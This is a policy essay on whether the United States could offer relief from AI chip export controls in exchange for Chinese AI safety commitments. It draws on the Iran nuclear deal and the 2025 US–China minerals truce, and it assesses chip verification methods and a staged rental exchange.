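American regulations let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspend or revoke an export license without notice. BIS can also rewrite its rules without asking for public comment, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). It filed that document on November 5, and the document took effect four days later. China already saw how quickly American policy can change in the H20 ban of 2025.

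The United States also takes a risk by delivering chips. If China broke its commitments after receiving 200,000 H200s, the United States could stop further sales and refuse spare parts, but the chips would keep working. Their value would fall as better chips came out, though the loss could still last several years, which is a long time in AI.

Reducing one country's risk without increasing the other's is difficult. If the United States delivered a large stock of chips at the start, China wouldn't need to fear a cutoff, but Washington would have little left to withhold. If Washington delivered a few each month, China would depend on continued American goodwill. If China broke a promise to restrict open-weight models, nobody could recall the ones it had released.

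The INF Treaty largely avoided this, because neither country gained any military power from the other's scrap metal, and a government that changed its mind would have had to build new missiles. When the treaty ended in August 2019, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile within weeks, but the Army didn't receive its first battery of a new launcher, called Typhon, until late 2022. (The treaty didn't prevent all cheating. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and this was its main stated reason for leaving.)

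### Who can undo an American promise

A Chinese negotiator would have to worry that any of three parties could undo a promise to lift controls. BIS could revoke licenses or change the rules, though normally with the president's approval. The next president could reverse the policy, as Trump did in 2025 with the Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule. Congress could ban the sales by law.

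A treaty would bind a later president only slightly more tightly. President George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, and Trump left the INF Treaty the same way. Six months is still more warning than China would get before BIS revoked a license. A treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where both parties are trying to tighten the controls.

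In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures on chip exports to the annual defense bill. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House approved its version of the bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). On December 3 Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). They needed only his approval to go into the final text, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of December 5 neither chamber had held a final vote on that text.

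The three measures would do different things:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, to China for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and it also covers remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
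- The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment, though Faisal reports that negotiators have softened its rules on servicing.

The AI Overwatch Act matters most for a trade with China. If it became law at the end of December, no president could offer Blackwell until the middle of 2028 without going back to Congress. The H200 would remain available, but Beijing has shown limited interest in it. The 30-day window for Congress to block a license may matter less than it seems. Congress has a similar power over arms sales and has never used it to stop one, because the president can veto the resolution. Even so, Chinese officials would see each license fought over in public in Washington.

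Congress could still drop the measures from the defense bill. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got Congress to remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. But Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, and a president who dislikes one part must sign or veto the whole bill. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

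### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the best historical test of lifting restrictions as a concession. Sanctions, like chip controls, deny the target something it would otherwise have, and the United States offered to lift some of them in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear program. China was a party to the deal, so Chinese officials saw firsthand what followed.

Iran had to act first. It removed about two-thirds of its uranium-enrichment centrifuges, sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia, and filled a reactor core with concrete. On January 16, 2016, after international inspectors confirmed these steps, the United States stopped punishing foreign companies that bought Iranian oil or dealt with most Iranian banks. The EU ended its oil embargo, and Iran regained access to tens of billions of dollars frozen abroad. The United States kept most of its own trade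 embargo but agreed to license sales of passenger aircraft.

Some of the sanctions relief worked quickly. Iran's oil exports roughly doubled, and its economy grew by more than 10% in the first year. Oil buyers didn't need much confidence that the relief would last, because they could pay for one cargo and decide later about the next.

Banks were much more cautious. They still couldn't process Iranian payments through the American financial system, and they remembered that the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion over dealings with Iran, Sudan and Cuba. In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London to assure them that legitimate business was now allowed. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer and a former head of sanctions policy at the US Treasury, replied in the press that the bank had no intention of doing any new business involving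 Iran. Without large banks, Iran had trouble financing big projects.

Aircraft are the closest parallel to AI chips, because both European and American manufacturers needed licenses from Washington to sell Iran planes with American parts. Iran Air ordered 200 planes from Airbus, Boeing and ATR. It had received 16 when American sanctions returned, none of them from Boeing.

In March 2015, before the deal was complete, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen." Congress reviewed the agreement that summer, and its opponents lacked the votes to block it. Trump withdrew on May 8, 2018, although the inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. He objected that some of the limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover missiles. The Treasury revoked the aircraft licenses, and the remaining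 sanctions returned in two stages by November. European governments opposed the withdrawal and promised to protect their companies' trade with Iran, but most large companies left because they had more to lose in the American market. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year and then began to exceed them.

China could draw an obvious conclusion: it might keep its promises and lose the relief anyway. But several differences make the Iranian case a poor guide to how much a chip deal would deliver while it lasted:

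- A chip sale needs fewer willing participants, and Chinese companies have no general difficulty paying foreign suppliers. Rented data centers are more like the Iranian projects, because they depend on cautious lenders.
- The United States and its partners had tightened the Iran sanctions partly to bring about a nuclear agreement. Washington adopted the chip controls to preserve its lead, so more Americans would object to giving them up.
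- Inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges. It would be far harder to confirm that Chinese companies weren't secretly training a more capable AI model.
- Iran could do little to the American economy when Trump withdrew, whereas China can cut off minerals that American factories need.

The first difference makes a chip deal more promising than the Iran deal, and the next two make it less so. The fourth could make American promises to China more reliable than those to Iran.

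### The October 2025 truce

On September 30, 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule. It extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organizations, so that those organizations couldn't buy through subsidiaries.

China responded in October by greatly expanding its controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. It claimed authority over some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material, much as the United States does over foreign chips. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. On October 30 he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, and the two governments agreed to suspend their new controls for a year. China also suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had imposed in December 2024 in retaliation for American chip controls.

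The suspensions have continued, but for shorter periods. CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026) reported in September that the two sides had agreed to only a short extension. On November 9 the United States and China each moved a deadline to January 10, 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) says the Chinese suspension also covers controls on certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology.

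| Suspended control | First imposed | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | January 10, 2027 |
| China's wider rare earth controls | October 2025 | January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | December 2024 | January 2027 |

Reports differ on the exact date in the last row. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) gives January 27, while The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) says the extension aligns the ban with the measures that expire on January 10.

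The truce was therefore still in force in early December 2026. It had left in place China's narrower rare earth controls of April 2025, which still required exporters to get licenses.

### Why it is easier to trade one control for another

Each government can quickly tell whether the other is keeping the truce. If China stops shipping gallium, American buyers will complain within weeks. If BIS revives the Affiliates Rule, it has to say so publicly. But the United States might not discover for months that China had broken a promise to test AI models more carefully or train them more slowly, because that work happens inside company data centers.

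Each government can also retaliate in kind. In the invented example, one side had already given everything it could, so the other gained by breaking the deal. Under the truce, each government gives a little at a time. If the United States brings back its rule, it gains some control over Chinese subsidiaries but soon loses mineral supplies. If China withholds the minerals, the United States can bring back the rule.

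This kind of retaliation works only if the victim survives the first betrayal. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to know each other, the prospect of later punishment can't deter either from shooting, because the victim would be dead. A country that goes a month without gallium can still retaliate. It might not be able to after a secret breach of a pacing deal, if full recursive self-improvement gives the first country to achieve it a decisive advantage. If the advantage builds up gradually, the other country would have time to respond, and the promise would be easier to enforce.

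The truce has been easier to enforce than a safety deal would be, but it has achieved less. The United States suspended a rule that had been in force for about six weeks, and China suspended the controls it had announced in response. Apart from the pause in the gallium ban, this mostly put the two countries back where they had been in September 2025. They still disagree about what they agreed to. Stan describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions while China keeps exporting minerals. When the United States issued its remote access rule in November 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said the rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides." American officials have complained that magnets arrive too slowly. China can slow such shipments by delaying licenses, without openly breaking the truce.

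### Whether China's mineral controls protect it

China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times. China's mineral controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. They may also explain why the Affiliates Rule is still suspended, although many in Washington want tougher enforcement. An American president who broke a promise on chips would have to consider how renewed Chinese mineral controls would affect carmakers and weapons factories, a risk the United States did not face when it left the Iran deal.

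But BIS issued the remote access rule despite the threat, on November 16, when the gallium suspension had only 11 days left. China could have retaliated just by letting the suspension expire, but it extended the suspension even though the rule put a lot of its computing power at risk. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from rented data centers abroad by the end of 2027.

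Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said that Beijing was showing "some patience" while Washington decided what to do. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China still had a "re-escalation switch" if the next American move went further. They may be right that Beijing is waiting to see how strictly the United States enforces the rule. Or China may not want to use its leverage over anything less than an open break, because cutting off minerals hurts its own exporters and encourages Americans to find other suppliers. In that case the mineral controls protect China against the return of the Affiliates Rule, or perhaps a sudden end to all chip sales, but not against a series of smaller restrictions.

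The threat also works better on presidents than on Congress. Lawmakers kept pursuing the three chip measures throughout the truce, despite Beijing's objections. If the defense bill becomes law in December with these measures included, China will have to decide by January 10 whether it counts as the further move Zhao had in mind.

China's mineral controls also make it harder to trade chips for AI safety. They let China win relief from American controls by supplying minerals, which is easier for it than restraining its AI companies. In July 2025, Lutnick linked the return of the H20 to rare earth magnets, and that autumn's truce again exchanged relief from American controls for minerals. As long as American factories depend on Chinese minerals, a president will be under pressure to trade relief for gallium and magnets instead of AI safety.

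## What a credible chips-for-cooperation offer would contain

A president who wanted Chinese restraint on AI more than gallium or magnets would have to bargain differently from the way Washington did in 2025 and 2026. It offered H200s that Beijing mostly wouldn't let in, and it asked for no commitment on AI in return. A credible offer would have to meet five conditions:

- Beijing wants the item and will let Chinese companies use it.
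- Washington can deliver it, because the allies and companies it depends on will cooperate.
- Each American step answers a Chinese act that Americans can observe.
- Either side can stop partway through without losing much.
- The exchange finishes before Chinese chips take away its value.

Small steps let each government see what the other has done before it gives more, but they take time. Forecasts suggest that the controls will hold their value through 2027 and may be losing it every year by the 2030s. It therefore looks safe to spread the steps over about two years, but not over ten.

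### Five designs

An offer could take at least five forms:

- Chip sales in installments. Washington licenses a batch of AI chips each time China takes an agreed step.
- Licensed remote access. Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud companies, under licenses that BIS renews as long as China complies.
- A freeze. Washington adds no new chip controls while China keeps its commitments.
- The Secure Chips Agreement, a 2024 proposal by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield. Countries may import the best AI chips if they meet international safeguards.
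- Mutual pacing. Both countries slow their most advanced AI development.

| Design | Beijing wants it | Washington can deliver it | Steps answer visible acts | Either side can stop cheaply | Finishes in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installments | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Licensed remote access | Probably | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Freeze | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
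| Secure Chips Agreement | Doubtful | Partly | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Mutual pacing | Unclear | Not now | Not yet | Only if cheating comes to light fast | Less of a concern |

Chip sales are easy to split into batches. Washington could approve 20,000 H200s, wait for China to act, and then approve 20,000 more. If China stopped cooperating, it would keep the chips it had, but Washington would have lost only one batch. The main doubt is whether Beijing would allow the imports. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests matching the quality of exported chips to that of China's own and keeping the American advantage in total computing power fixed. That would limit the harm to the United States, but Beijing has the least reason to admit chips that are no better than Huawei's.

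Remote access avoids this problem because the chips never enter China. ByteDance and Alibaba already train models in foreign data centers, and Beijing hasn't stopped them. An American cloud company can see how many chips each customer uses and can cut off service immediately. After a cutoff, China would keep any models it had trained but no hardware. Chinese companies would bear more of the risk, since a cutoff halfway through a training run could waste months of work. A license could reduce that risk by guaranteeing them, say, 90 days' notice. Rhodium Group argues that any coherent policy has to begin by stopping smuggling and unregulated rentals. A trade would also require this, because companies won't choose supervised chips if they can rent others without conditions.

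A freeze on new controls would benefit China without requiring it to import anything. Washington could renew the freeze every few months, as the two governments have renewed their truce over minerals. But a president can't bind Congress or the allies to it. And if China did only half of what it had promised, Washington's only response would be a new control, which might end the whole deal.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

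*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a design based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids its members to export nuclear material to states that don't meet international safeguards. An International AI Agency would set similar safeguards for AI, and members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met them. To qualify, a country would have to require its developers to report large training runs in advance, protect their models from theft and share the results of safety tests.

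The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Chipmakers give each advanced chip a unique ID, and members track its owners in a registry.
2. Auditors make random checks, and the last registered owner answers for any missing chip.
3. Chipmakers add security features, which could include location checks.
4. Members withhold the best chips from countries that haven't joined.

Belfield argues that stockpiled chips don't stay state-of-the-art for long. New generations arrive so quickly that developers have to keep buying, so a country that broke the rules and lost access would soon fall behind. If so, continued access would give a country a lasting incentive to comply, unlike a single sale. Chatham House doubts that chips are a permanent chokepoint, because better algorithms, weak enforcement and a gray market have already undermined that idea.

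Belfield expects the agency to start without China because of the hostility between the US and China, Chinese resentment of the chip controls and Western fear of espionage. China could gain access later by meeting the safeguards, an option the present controls don't offer. He concedes that the plan might seem to divide countries unfairly into those allowed a dangerous technology and those not allowed it, and that it would encourage smuggling. In 2024 he thought diversion was fairly small, but later estimates are much higher, so the smuggling objection is stronger now.

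The agreement would probably come too late to help in bargaining with China. Belfield says such institutions may take years or decades to build. The International Atomic Energy Agency adopted its model agreement on inspections 13 years after its founding. China may not need the chips by the time an agreement is in place. A deal between the two governments could still adopt Belfield's rule that access follows inspection.

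### Why pacing is closest to a weapons bargaining chip

Under mutual pacing, each country limits its own program, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile defenses in the ABM Treaty. The United States doesn't have to supply China with anything, and China doesn't have to let in American goods. Better Chinese chips would make the deal more valuable to the United States, since China would be limiting a more capable program. The United States could still use chip controls as a threat to get China to negotiate, as in Goldstein and Salib's plan.

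The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls its version Plan A. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a plan in which each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and companies would train models only in audited facilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much stricter rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead in AI, but they think that superintelligence, AI far smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction.

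A country with 100 missile interceptors in 1972 still had 100 a year later, but AI developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computation. A cap on training computation therefore allows more capable models every year unless governments lower it or restrict research too, as Scher and colleagues propose.

Pacing is also risky for whichever country is ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates that if the leader advances more slowly than the follower's own research does, the follower overtakes it unless the leader finishes first. Even a slowdown that preserves the lead shortens the time the follower needs to catch up later. Both countries gain from restraint, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret, and a race remains a stable outcome. Pacing resembles the Cold War treaties most closely in what each side gives up, but it needs far more intrusive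 inspection than missiles did.

### What China could give

China would give up the least by reporting incidents, and the reports could go through the channel that the two governments agreed on in September. The governments would first have to decide what counts as an incident. The Center for American Progress paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* had urged them to find a way to define urgent safety concerns. American experts could investigate whether a report was true, but an omission would be harder to detect, because a month with an unreported incident would look the same as a month without one. The best test would be whether China reported an incident that Washington had already learned about from other sources.

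Shared testing is easier to check. If a Chinese model is open-weight, American testers can download it and repeat the tests. For closed models, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, so that neither side learns the other's secrets. It could show that the tested model matches the one in use without revealing the model to the testers. On Nvidia's H100, this works for only one chip at a time, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), while the largest models need many. Existing chips also might not withstand an attack by a government.

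China could also promise better security for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. RAND, a research organization, has defined five levels of security. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Auditors could examine a company's defenses and try to break in, though China might insist that the auditors come from a third country. Security doesn't help with open-weight models, whose developers give the weights away, so China would also have to promise not to publish the most dangerous models. Outsiders could easily check whether it kept that promise.

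China would give up the most by accepting training limits, which would cap the number of calculations in a single training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a strict ceiling on total training. The ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations, a thousandfold difference.

The choice of compute threshold determines what inspectors have to find. If an H100 does about 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a thousand of them could do 10²⁴ calculations in a month. They would use about 1.4 megawatts, little enough to hide in an ordinary industrial building. To reach 10²⁷, a developer would need 100,000 H100s for nearly ten months and about 140 megawatts, which is much harder to conceal.

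### How ready the checks are

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, how many each data center has and what they are doing.

Location checks rely on timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within 2 milliseconds of the question, the chip must be within 300 kilometers of the server. Ansari considers the software version nearly ready and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, prefers these pings, backed by physical inspections, to other ways of locating chips. But it calls the cost "non-trivial" and warns of significant shortcomings. A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could fake its location. Avellar points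 out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that pings are also of little use for locating chips still in transit or in a warehouse.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among methods that include pings and periodic audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, since a smuggler who knows the date can move the evidence. This is a sensible objection, and Commerce could address it when it writes the rules.

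The two sides in Congress disagree about whether the technology works. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, cites working prototypes on Nvidia chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could comply (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

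The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could make the chips less secure. Beijing has similarly complained about back doors, so it might accept visiting inspectors more readily than location pings from the chips. The bill would not help locate the chips that Huawei makes and sells in China.

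Data center inspections need no new technology. Inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Ansari rates inspections as usable today, and Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. To protect trade secrets, Belfield proposes that inspectors look only at randomly chosen chips or racks. However, the visits require a lot of staff, and BIS already struggles to enforce its own controls. Video tours are cheaper, but Avellar notes that AI could fake the footage. Inspecting declared data centers also won't reveal undeclared ones.

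Workload checks are less mature. In research that Ansari cites, software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the operators weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who are.

A stricter method accounts for every hour of chip time. The operator logs each job, and inspectors re-run a sample on computers that both sides trust. The inspectors then work out whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. Suppose, for illustration, that a data center has 10,000 H100s and can explain 97 percent of their time. The remaining 3 percent is 216,000 chip-hours a month. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁴ calculations takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so the operator could finish one within four months using only the unexplained hours. If the ceiling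 were 10²⁷, a forbidden run would need at least a thousand times as many chip-hours, so the unexplained 3 percent would hardly matter.

Chips that count their own calculations would give better evidence, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that a government could probably get around most technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. They think whistleblower programs and interviews could start with little preparation. Those methods depend on people willing to expose their own government's cheating, which would be very dangerous in China.

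For now, the checks work best on computing power that the United States provides, because American cloud companies already record customers' usage for billing. A secret violation of a training limit would most likely happen on chips that China makes and installs itself, where the checks work worst.

### A three-step exchange

A deal could begin with rented computing power and move toward pacing. The quantities in this example are invented. At each step, China acts first, and Washington allows three months of rentals after confirming that China has acted.

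| Step | China's act | American response | China's gain | China's cost, and its loss if Washington defects | American gain | American cost, and its loss if China defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lets inspectors count the chips at two large data centers | Rental of 25,000 chips | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Submits new models to shared tests and doesn't publish any that fail | Rental of 100,000 chips | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
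| 3 | Caps its training runs and admits inspectors | Rental of 400,000 chips and an equal American cap | 12 | 8 | 11 | 6 |

Each additional chip helps research less than the one before, so China's gain grows more slowly than the number of chips. If both sides comply, China and the United States each gain 9 over the three steps.

Washington loses the full amount in the last column only if China fakes compliance, or stops complying as the rentals begin and nobody notices for three months. Otherwise Washington can end the rentals early. China risks more because it moves first. If Washington refused to allow the rentals after step 1, China would have shown two data centers to foreigners for nothing. If Washington did the same in step 3, China would have held back its best AI companies for a few months for nothing.

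The prospect of later steps discourages cheating at first. In step 1, China could save 1 by cheating but would give up 7 from the two steps that follow. In step 2, it could save 3 but would give up 4. In step 3, it could save 8 and would have nothing more to lose, so it should cheat. Washington can foresee this and would refuse to start step 3. But then China has no reason to comply in step 2, and the same reasoning rules out steps 2 and 1, so the deal never starts.

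The governments could avoid this by renewing step 3 every three months with no fixed end. China could still save 8 by cheating for one quarter, but it would lose 4 in every quarter afterward, so it should comply if it expects the deal to last at least three more quarters. If inspectors took nine months to notice the cheating, China could save 24, and it should comply only if it expected the deal to last at least seven more quarters.

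An open-ended deal would also be hard to complete before Chinese chips replace American ones. As Chinese chips improved, renting American ones would be worth less to Beijing, and its reason to comply would have to come more from the American cap. The deal would gradually change from a trade of chips for safety into mutual pacing.

### Objections to the trade

McGuire thinks China has little willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety. A step-by-step exchange doesn't require much goodwill, since Beijing only has to want the next batch of chips more than it minds the next concession. But his doubts about verification do apply to training limits, and Washington shouldn't trade chips for a cap it can't check. It could trade them for inspections and for keeping dangerous models unpublished, although someone who thinks only a slowdown would make AI safe will find these concessions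 too small to be worth any chips. They might still be useful practice for later AI agreements. Avellar suggests that governments could use export controls to test verification methods for such agreements.

The Institute for Security and Technology finds that H200 sales help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term, apparently without changing China's push for self-reliance. This supports the objection that relief strengthens a rival, and the United States doesn't get the lasting Chinese dependence that was supposed to justify the sales. Rentals limit the damage because China keeps no chips. If the United States has 900 units of computing power and China has 100, renting 10 of the American units to China lowers the ratio from 9 to 1 to about 8 to 1. Washington should accept that loss only in exchange for restraint that it values more.

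Whether the offer seems to give up too much also depends on the alternative. Rentals with conditions would be better than H200 sales without any, but they look much less attractive next to the strict enforcement modeled by Rhodium, if a president would carry it out.

Offering chips for safety measures could also encourage China to withhold them. Beijing has its own reasons to stop terrorists from using Chinese models to make biological weapons. If Washington offered chips for the relevant tests, Chinese officials might delay them and ask for more. The example therefore includes no chips for incident reports or exchanges of testing methods, which the September dialogue can cover anyway. Washington should reserve relief from export controls for steps China wouldn't take for its own sake, such as admitting American inspectors.

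Washington can't easily tell from outside which models China would have kept private anyway, so it might give China chips for withholding them. Small chip allowances with early expiry dates would reduce this waste but not eliminate it.

### Whether the November rule created something to trade

The United States has something new to offer because the remote access rule requires licenses for large chip rentals. BIS can now decide how many chips a company may rent, for how long and under what supervision. The rule's February 2027 deadline for existing data centers would be a convenient date for a first exchange.

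Nothing suggests that the administration wrote the rule in order to trade it. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang. Washington could still trade it, as it did with weapons it had built for other reasons.

China may refuse to make concessions to regain access that it had without them until November. If it did make them, it would have reason to expect Washington to impose more restrictions to trade away, and Washington would have reason to expect China to withhold more safety measures for the same purpose. China would be more likely to accept an offer that improved on the old arrangement, for example with two-year licenses and guaranteed notice before any cutoff. Companies that rented under the old policy had neither protection when it ended in November.

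The opportunity could disappear in several ways. The AI Overwatch Act also covers remote access, so Congress may leave the president less freedom to offer it. If BIS refuses nearly every application, Chinese companies will look for smaller unlicensed sites or move to Huawei's chips. If it approves most of them on commercial grounds, Washington will have allowed the rentals, as it did H200 sales, without asking China for anything in return.
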